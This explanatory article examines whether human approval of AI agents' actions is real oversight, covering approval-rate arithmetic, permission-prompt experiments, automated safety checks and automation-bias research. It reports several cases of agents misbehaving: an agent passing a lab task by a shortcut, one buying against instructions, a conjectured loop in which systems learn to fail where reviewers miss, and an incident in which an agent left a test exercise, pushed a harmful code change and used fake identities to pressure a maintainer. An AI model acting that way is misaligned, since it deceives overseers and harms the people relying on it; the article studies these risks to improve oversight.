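# Human sign-off on the work of AI agents: real oversight or rubber stamp

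## What is a human sign-off on an agent's work, and when is it a rubber stamp?

A human sign-off is a person's approval that lets the work of an AI agent take effect. An agent is an AI system that takes actions or makes deals on someone's behalf, such as running commands on a computer, sending email, ordering groceries or bargaining with a supplier. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Companies that sell agents offer the sign-off as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Neither fact establishes how much protection a sign-off gives, but this can be partly measured.

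Suppose the office manager of a small accounting firm tells an agent to find an IT support supplier for at most $2,000 a month and not to tie the firm down for more than a year. The agent negotiates with a supplier, and an hour later the manager's phone shows a short summary with an "Approve" button. The summary gives the supplier's name, a price of $1,850 a month, a four-hour response time and a twelve-month term. The manager presses the button. The summary left out a clause on page eleven of the fourteen-page contract, which renews it for three more years unless the firm gives notice ninety days before the term ends.

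The firm is invented, but its situation is fairly ordinary. By July 2026, agents were already negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Consumers have agents too. In September, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that keep working after the user has left and ask for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and on 2 December OpenAI lowered the subscription needed to use them from $100 a month to $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

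OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November, which lets its agents pay merchants but requires a person to approve every purchase. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) expects that rule to disappear and thinks it should, arguing that an agent that needs permission for each purchase is little more than a faster checkout.

### Approving a plan, an action or an outcome

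The manager in the example approved a finished contract, but the firm could have required approval at a different stage. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe how an agent turns a goal into a plan, the plan into actions and the actions into an output, with a possible point of review at each stage. They also distinguish between two things a user hands over, the task itself and the discretion to decide how to do it. A sign-off at one stage can leave most of the agent's use of that discretion unexamined.

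Approving the plan takes little effort and comes before anything irreversible has happened. The manager might have agreed to "get quotes from four suppliers and take the cheapest under $2,000". But a plan leaves many choices open, and agents revise their plans as they go. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) notes that someone who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice the agent then makes.

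Approving single actions means answering a permission prompt before the agent acts, for example before it sends a counteroffer or deletes a file. The prompt shows the reviewer a specific action but may not show the information needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) designs its approvals around this problem. Five small concessions to the IT supplier can each look reasonable and still add up to a bad contract. Long tasks also produce too many prompts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls in-the-loop approval of every action "impossible by construction" for an agent that plans and acts over a long task.

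In ratification, a reviewer approves a finished outcome, seeing the whole result at once but not the steps that produced it. Passi and Singh watched researchers in a computational biology laboratory test an agent on video data of fruit flies. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with a light on and with it off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. Anyone who signed off on the output alone would have approved a method that could fail on the next batch of flies.

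A ratification can also be empty because it comes too late. If the agent does something irreversible before it asks for approval, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control". If the agent had signed with the IT supplier before showing the manager the button, the manager's click would have changed nothing.

### What a sign-off is for

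Most people who call for a human sign-off want it to catch errors. The manager's click didn't serve that purpose, at least for the renewal clause, but it may have served others.

It may have given consent. A principal is entitled to decide what happens to its own money, even if it decides badly. But consent has a scope, and an approve button tends to make that scope unclear. Wagman imagines an agent that plans a family trip within a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel forty minutes from the beach, then accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that drops the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman writes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge". The accounting firm's manager agreed to a price and a twelve-month term, but it is harder to say whether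 that click also covered the renewal.

A sign-off can also assign responsibility by recording who approved an action. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) shows what happens without one. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 and not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task the user set. A log showing whether anyone approved that purchase would do much to settle the dispute.

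A sign-off can shift responsibility to someone who had no real chance to prevent the harm. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warned that adding a human to an automated decision does not in itself improve the outcome and should not be used to deflect accountability for it. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a user in this position, who takes the blame as the front of a car takes the impact of a crash.

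Finally, a sign-off can deter bad work by creating a risk of getting caught, even if the reviewer is not very good at catching it. Suppose the IT supplier would gain $1,000 from a hidden clause but lose $50,000 of business if the firm found it. Hiding the clause then pays only if the chance of discovery is below about 2%. A reviewer who catches one such clause in twenty is therefore enough to deter this supplier, as long as the supplier believes that somebody reads.

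### The arithmetic of a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is a sign-off that the reviewer would have given whether the outcome was good or bad. This definition doesn't depend on how much effort the reviewer made or whether they were sincere.

Three numbers make this exact. Let p be the share of outcomes that are bad. Let d be the catch rate, the share of bad outcomes that the reviewer rejects, and f the false rejection rate, the share of good outcomes that the reviewer rejects. The reviewer then rejects p × d of all cases rightly and (1 − p) × f of them wrongly, and approves the rest:

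approval rate = 1 − [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

If 20 of 1,000 deals are bad, p is 2%. A perfect reviewer rejects exactly those 20. A reviewer who instead rejects 20 deals at random has d and f both equal to 2%.

| Out of 1,000 deals | Perfect reviewer | Random reviewer (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad deals rejected | 20 | 0.4 |
| Good deals rejected | 0 | 19.6 |
| Deals approved | 980 | 980 |
| Bad deals among those approved | 0 | 19.6 |

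Both approve 98%. After the random reviewer has finished, 2% of the approved deals are bad, just as before anyone looked.

What separates the two is the gap between d and f. Among the deals a reviewer rejects, the share of bad ones is p × d ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f], and that is larger than p only if d is larger than f. When d equals f, a rejection carries no information about the deal and neither does an approval. (If d were smaller than f, the firm would do better to reverse the reviewer's decisions.)

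*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight this way, as a problem of signal detection. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to raise the alarm. A reviewer who only becomes stricter will reject more bad deals and more good ones. To get better at telling them apart, the reviewer needs better evidence or needs to make better use of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes the same view and lists badly designed interfaces, too little time, and lapses of attention, motivation and training among the things that stop people from noticing a warning sign. The accounting firm's manager may have been alert, but anyone who reads only the summary will miss a clause it leaves out.

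A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is doing a good job. The share of bad work matters too, because a reviewer can't catch more bad items than they reject. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. That rate would be compatible with flawless review if 7% of the requests were bad, but if 10% were bad, reviewers caught at most 70% of them. Deterrence can also raise the approval rate, because when suppliers behave well in expectation of a check, less of the work is bad and even an excellent reviewer approves nearly everything.

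### Telling review from stamping

To measure d, a firm has to know which deals were bad, and if it already knew that, it would hardly need the reviewer. It can instead seed the real cases with known errors and count how many the reviewer stops. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call these seeded errors canaries and treat each missed one as direct evidence of degraded judgement. If the firm adds 50 contracts with hidden renewal clauses to the queue and the reviewer stops 30, the catch rate for hidden renewal clauses is around 60%. The rate for inflated prices could be quite different. Seeded errors also don't measure f. A reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%, so somebody has to recheck a sample of the rejections too.

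Decision times are easier to collect. A four-second approval of a fourteen-page contract is good evidence that nobody read it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that shrink while approval rates hold steady, or that don't grow when the agent's work becomes more complex. A long review is much weaker evidence that the work was checked effectively. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw agents on coding tasks. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely.

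Reversals such as cancellations, refunds and disputes reveal bad outcomes that got past the reviewer, but they come late. The accounting firm, for example, would learn of its renewal clause only in the thirteenth month. Counting reversals also underestimates how many bad outcomes the reviewer missed, because a fault that nobody notices leads to no reversal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the human agreed with the system, which does not depend on someone complaining.

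Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent, and reading a decline as a possible sign of growing acquiescence. This signal needs more care than they give it, because disagreement also declines when the agent improves. If a better agent reduces the share of bad deals from 2% to 0.2%, a perfect reviewer's rejections fall from 20 per thousand to 2. The rejection count alone can't distinguish this from a reviewer who has given up, but seeded errors can, because the firm controls how many there are.

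### The argument that agents push people out

In an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies build agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires or, in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Passi and Singh argue that agents overload their users, who are trying to get something done while also judging steps that arrive faster than anyone can study them. They give the example of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east, and the agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer. Builders have mostly responded by adding places to intervene, because a confirmation prompt is easier to make than a usable account of what the agent has done. Passi and Singh hold that a person can intervene effectively only with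 enough knowledge of the system, visibility into its actions and control over its behaviour. They call oversight without these nominal.

Mitchell and colleagues think people who supervise agents are losing skill, on top of showing automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill as an "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared that operator is when the machine fails.

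The last step is a feedback loop, because developers often train and evaluate AI systems on human approval. A tired reviewer approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next review even shallower, without anyone intending it. This also reverses the deterrent effect of review, since a system that has learned which failures people tend to miss can limit its failures to those kinds.

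Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, they argue, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise in the middle of a running plan. They concede much of the case that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but note that explanations can be wrong or raise undeserved trust, and that no interface prevents fatigue in a long session. They also reject the idea that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary, partly because systems trained on human preferences would learn from the ratings of worn-out reviewers.

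Some steps of this argument have better support than others. Anyone who opens a log can see the load. The evidence for lost skill comes largely from other kinds of automation, self-reports and early studies of chatbot users, including one of brain activity during essay writing. The feedback loop is a conjecture. The paper calls it "potential" and gives no example of a deployed agent whose summaries have drifted in this way. *The Oversight Fallacy* doesn't provide independent confirmation, since Samir Passi is an author of both works.

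Fewer bad deals can get through even as oversight gets worse. If p is the share of deals that are bad and d is the share of those that the reviewer catches, the share of all deals that are bad and get through is p × (1 − d). With 2% bad deals and a catch rate of 80%, four bad deals in a thousand get through. If the agent improves until only 0.2% are bad and the reviewer stops looking altogether, two in a thousand get through, half as many as before. Mitchell and colleagues would answer that the remaining failures are the rare and unfamiliar ones, where human judgement matters most. They may be right. In this example, the firm ends up worse off if the remaining failures cost, on average, more than twice as much as the earlier ones.

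## What happens when people's approvals of agent actions are tested?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment that used seeded errors to measure how often people stop a dangerous action. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment, where an agent asked for their approval as it worked. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

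### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, a setting in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
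|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either one is enough to stop a command, the tester and the check together stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone stops 89.0%, so the human tester adds about half a percentage point.

Testers added less to the software check because they tended to miss the same commands it did. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. The commands that got past the software were probably harder for people to catch too. The combined figure also assumes that people would look just as carefully if they knew that software was checking as well, which may be optimistic.

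Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Unless the command's timing was random, some of the decline could be because fast clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Long sessions can't explain most of the misses, because even early on testers let through about five dangerous commands in six.

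Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the article that announced auto mode as the new default. The choice of commands may also have favoured the check, because the commands Anthropic considers clearly dangerous are probably close to the ones it built the check to block. This is hard to judge because the article gives no examples. In a blog post the next day, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't keep a system safe, but pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim, also in the article, that auto mode resists hidden instructions planted in web pages and files.

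The testers' situation differed from ordinary work in ways that could have raised or lowered the catch rate. The code wasn't theirs, so a disastrous command wouldn't have harmed them, and a developer with a year of work at risk might check more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. It isn't obvious which effect was larger. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the experiment didn't reproduce that kind of review.

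The article also gives no false rejection rate for the testers or the check in the experiment. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, puts the check's false rejection rate on ordinary work at 0.4%, so blanket blocking doesn't explain the check's 89% result.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use, having earlier put the figure at 93%. The company thinks this high rate suggests that many users click through by reflex.

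Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so it is hard to tell from a 97% approval rate alone how many dangerous ones get through. If only 1% of prompts asked for something harmful, people could approve 97% of all prompts whether they caught all, some or none of the harmful ones.

Users who reject 3% of all prompts can't be wrongly rejecting much more than 3% of the harmless ones, as long as harmful ones are rare. The testers in the experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, so a dangerous command seems to have been at least four times as likely to be refused as a harmless one. By that measure their review was poor, but it wasn't quite a rubber stamp, which would have refused both at the same rate. After fifty prompts, though, the testers refused about 5% of dangerous commands, and the difference from 3% is too small to mean much. The comparison is also rough,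 because ordinary users may behave differently from testers.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to say no to the agent. That doesn't prove they read plans more carefully than commands, because a plan contains many more choices to disagree with. A user might reject a safe plan because they would rather do the work in a different order.

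The 97% also covers only actions that still produce a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips prompts. It doesn't count interruptions either, so a developer who approves every prompt may still watch the agent work and stop it later. In a survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. They stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen a bad approach or changed more than they had asked for.

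The same survey gives some support to Anthropic's suspicion. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. About 21% often did so for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or outside services.

Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully weren't much more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70% compared with 43%). The researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since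 heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more freely, and the association remained. All of these findings rely on developers' own reports of their behavior.

### Ordinary users and an overreaching assistant

In another August 2026 experiment, people who did not work in software did far better than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands, in a session that took about eleven minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

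Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest to the 44 people in that group. In the third, 35 people set standing rules before the day began.

When people had to approve each action, they approved 96 of 238 overreach actions (40.3%) and stopped the other 59.7%. They rejected only 5.9% of necessary actions. The share of overreach actions they stopped was more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped.

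Much of what participants let through was a single action: the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, and 30 of 34 people agreed. The catch rate rises to about 68% if that call is excluded. Only 7 of 34 let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling. Around a third approved each of the other actions: buying $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, and reading the user's bank transactions or private messages.

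Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if it's harmless. Someone who approves the insurance may simply want it and so have validly consented to the purchase, but the study still records a failure to block overreach. Someone could hardly have the same reason to approve a command that any developer would recognise as dangerous. So the 40.3% overstates how often people made a mistake, and the contrast with Anthropic's testers may be even larger than the difference between the two catch rates.

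### Why did Yan's participants catch more?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposed a display that shows an action's combined effect with earlier steps, and tested it on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. One group saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action, and another saw the proposed display, which included the user's original instruction and the relevant history.

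| Test | Bad requests | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all testers | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not given |
| Yan, per-action approval | 7 of 18 | 59.7% | 5.9% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, proposed display | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

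The short session can't be the main reason for Yan's higher catch rate. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session.

Frequent faults are a more likely explanation. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, while an Anthropic tester might see fifty harmless prompts before the dangerous one, and people watch less closely for things that rarely happen. One of Yan's designs partly tests this. A model screened the actions first and passed ten to the person, seven of them overreach. If a higher share of faults made people stricter, this group should have done better than the one that saw all 18, but it did slightly worse, approving 46.1% of the overreach. The explanation could still hold, because the groups had different instructions and both saw far more faults than real users do. Raising the share of faults from 39% to 70%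 may make no difference even if lowering it to 1% makes a large one. The paper on the 80-person experiment predicts that such a drop would matter and recommends varying the share of unsafe requests in future studies.

There is more direct evidence that the content of the prompt matters. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, such as "Read your recent bank transactions", and people needed only about eight seconds per decision. Coding agents typically show the command itself. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in products are a single line of raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command without its effects. For example, a command to run a setup script is short and looks routine,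 but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

In the 80-person experiment, half the requests were unsafe in every condition, and only what people saw varied. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with the conventional prompt, 43.3% when it included the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when they also saw the original instruction and a log of earlier steps. With the proposed display, which arranged the same facts around the action's consequence, they approved 24.2%, though this last improvement could be due to chance. Some of the overall gain came from people being stricter with all requests. But between the conventional prompt and the proposed display, refusals rose by about 31 percentage points for unsafe requests and only 6 for harmless ones, so people had also become better at telling the two apart.

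Better wording probably wouldn't close the whole gap with Anthropic's testers. A chart in Anthropic's article, which Willison reproduces, labels them "paid developers", who should be able to recognise a clearly dangerous command if they read it.

Prior practice may have helped Yan's participants look for overreach. Before the simulated day, they answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. Several described overreach almost exactly as it would appear later, such as an assistant deciding to read private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch". Of the seven overreach actions, only the call to the airport had no close counterpart among these questions, and it was the only one that nearly everybody approved. The call was also the most harmless of the seven, which might also explain why so many people approved it.

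Yan's participants also had nothing else to do. They were told that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", whereas the prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers in the middle of coding work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic work to do with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. That rate is similarly low to the one for Anthropic's testers, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the deception was subtler than a dangerous command in a prompt. Both rates come from people who were focused on their work, and both are far below the rates from people whose only job was to approve or deny.

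No experiment here cleanly separates these explanations. A useful one would keep Anthropic's coding sessions and change one thing at a time, describing the same dangerous command in plain language for some testers and showing it more often to others.

### Standing rules that left the decision open

Participants in Yan's third group could avoid many runtime decisions by setting standing rules in advance for four classes of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. For each class, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask first, or could never do it.

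They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. About 60% of the overreach went through in this group, compared with 40% among people who approved every action one by one. Yan's adjusted estimate of the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32. The difference from the group with the screening model was smaller and did not remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

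Participants approved most of the overreach actions that were allowed in this group. Of the 245 overreach actions, the rules automatically blocked 31 and allowed 15. The other 199 went to the participants as prompts, and they approved 133 of them, or 66.8%.

Part of that high approval rate comes from who saw the prompts. Someone who chose "never" for private information received no prompts about it, so the people still answering them were probably more permissive. This can't explain the group's weaker protection overall, because the 60% includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's design can't test that. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment ended. An analysis of the original sample gave a similar result, though with only 16 people in that group.

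People were reluctant to decide in advance about access to private information. No necessary task that day required it, so a rule of "never" would have blocked all the overreach in that class without blocking any necessary work. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They didn't know what requests would come, so keeping the decision open would have seemed reasonable. But people's later decisions often differed from their earlier preferences. They approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts that matched questions they had answered with "never" before the simulated day.

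Standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but Yan found no reliable saving in total time after including the time to set the rules. People in all three groups reported a similarly strong sense of control, so that feeling didn't indicate how much overreach they were allowing.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

An approver also has to cope with outsiders who try to influence the agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites with dark patterns, design tricks that push visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. Examples include a pre-ticked box to share personal data and an extra item slipped into a shopping basket. The 22 participants each did eight tasks themselves and supervised an agent on eight others. When supervising, they watched recorded runs of Operator, an OpenAI web-browsing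 agent, and could pause the recording or skip the rest if they disagreed with its actions.

Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. (The paper's count of 14 improvements includes the ties.) Some gains were large. When boxes were ticked in advance, 80% of supervisors avoided the manipulation, compared with 33% of people working alone. When questions were confusingly worded, 82% of supervisors avoided it, compared with 45%. But when a site made registration look compulsory, only 25% of supervisors avoided it, compared with 40% of people working alone. Each percentage comes from only about a dozen people.

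Not all of this improvement came from human oversight. When Tang and colleagues ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation in 11 of the 16 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. A supervisor who just let the recording run would have done well on those 11. The five tasks where Operator stopped are a better test of human oversight. On those, between 25% and 82% of supervisors avoided the manipulation, depending on the task. They usually did better than people working alone, but on three of the five tasks, at least half of them still fell for it.

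Supervisors succeeded partly because they were cautious. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, even if they hadn't noticed the website's manipulation. This counted as a success because every website in the experiment contained a manipulation. The same caution would produce false rejections on websites without one, but the experiment included no such websites, so it couldn't measure them.

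People also noticed less when supervising an agent. Asked whether they had noticed a dark pattern, supervisors answered no 66% of the time, compared with 59% when people worked alone. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones". Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices, because the screen showed its actions but not its reasons. A supervisor checking whether the agent had put a pack of bin bags in the basket could miss that the pack was smaller, which a shopper comparing packs would normally notice. One participant discovered this on going back to the site.

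### A code reviewer who refused

In July 2026, a human reviewer rejected a harmful code change from an AI agent that was actively trying to get past review. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running agents through a cybersecurity exercise. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. One agent went outside the exercise and proposed the change to a real open-source project, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The agent created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused.

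A student helped the maintainer by examining the proposed code and warning that it was harmful. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which draws on reporting by Reuters, reports that the student began to doubt this conclusion when two accounts, both belonging to the agent, argued against it. The student then ran the code in an isolated environment, evaluated it with help from an AI model, and confirmed that it was harmful.

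This review was very different from answering a permission prompt. The change came from a stranger rather than a tool the maintainer had chosen and put to work, and the project was the maintainer's own. There was time to investigate, and the student could test the code instead of judging it from a description. The change also could not enter the project without the maintainer's approval.

A single refusal isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers catch actions they should refuse, and AISI did not treat it as evidence that human review is dependable. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it described the margin in several cases as "narrow, resting on human vigilance". In response, it planned tighter internet controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

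## Why does careful review turn into automatic approval?

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists studied people who supervise machines, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and airport security lanes. They found several reasons why a conscientious reviewer may stop catching faults. The reviewer may rely too much on the machine, get tired, come to expect that nothing is wrong, or stop noticing prompts that look like all the previous ones. Another possible reason, less psychological, is that checking isn't worth the reviewer's time.

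### Leaning on an automated aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known experiments on automation bias in the 1990s, using simple flight simulators. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever the plane passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and the map never were.

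For six of the 100 events, the aid gave no message. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these events, while students who never had it missed 3%. Psychologists call such a miss an error of omission. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed it 65% of the time, which is an error of commission. The accounting firm's manager made an error of omission, because the summary left out the renewal clause and the manager didn't look for it. Anthropic's testers made errors of commission when they approved a dangerous command the agent presented.

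On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. But those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. They reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have been rationalizing their mistakes. The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

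In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested some obvious precautions. Adding a second crew member, ordering students to verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no measurable difference. Teaching students about automation bias reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but had no effect on errors of omission.

Professionals make these errors too. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights with similar traps. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable, regardless of their group, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing expected cues that had never appeared.

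*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of this research, found the bias in experts as well as novices. It also concluded that complacency, or poor monitoring of a machine, occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. The difference between Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers is consistent with this, since the testers were in the middle of coding.

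The bias looks smaller when people form their own view before they see the machine's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 assisted assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate of harmful reversals when it was wrong was higher than 7%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates worse. Someone approving an agent's action usually sees the agent's proposal before forming a view of their own.

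There is less evidence about language models. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on self-diagnosis with AI, cites research suggesting that wrong advice from a language model can sway even medically trained people who know AI well. The permission-prompt experiments are probably the closest thing to a replication with agents.

### Long watches and rare faults

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched. Volunteers watched a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and reported whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% after that.

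This vigilance decline resembles the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's coding sessions, but the tasks differ. The jump in Mackworth's test lasted only an instant, while a permission prompt stays on screen until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for cancer screening, where the image stays up until the radiologist moves on.

People also miss visible faults when those faults are rare. In a 2005 visual search study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a luggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more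 than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets more often, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and analyzed them using signal detection theory. The rarity of targets had a very large effect on how much evidence people wanted before they reported one, about 1.8 standard deviations on average, and professionals didn't differ significantly from novices in this. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell a target from its surroundings.

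Some of that shift is what a good statistician would recommend. With p again as the share of cases that are bad, a reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should reject a case only when the evidence favours "bad" over "good" by more than this factor:

[(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a miss]

Suppose a miss and a false rejection do equal harm. When half the cases are bad, a reviewer should reject a case if the evidence is more likely to appear in a bad case than in a good one. When only 1% are bad, the evidence should be more than 99 times as likely to appear in a bad case, so the reviewer is right to demand much stronger evidence. But if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false rejection, the 1% case needs no more evidence than the first, and a reviewer who has become harder to convince is making a serious mistake. People do respond to such stakes.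 *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that higher rewards for finding rare targets made people faster and more accurate, but that rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two were opposed.

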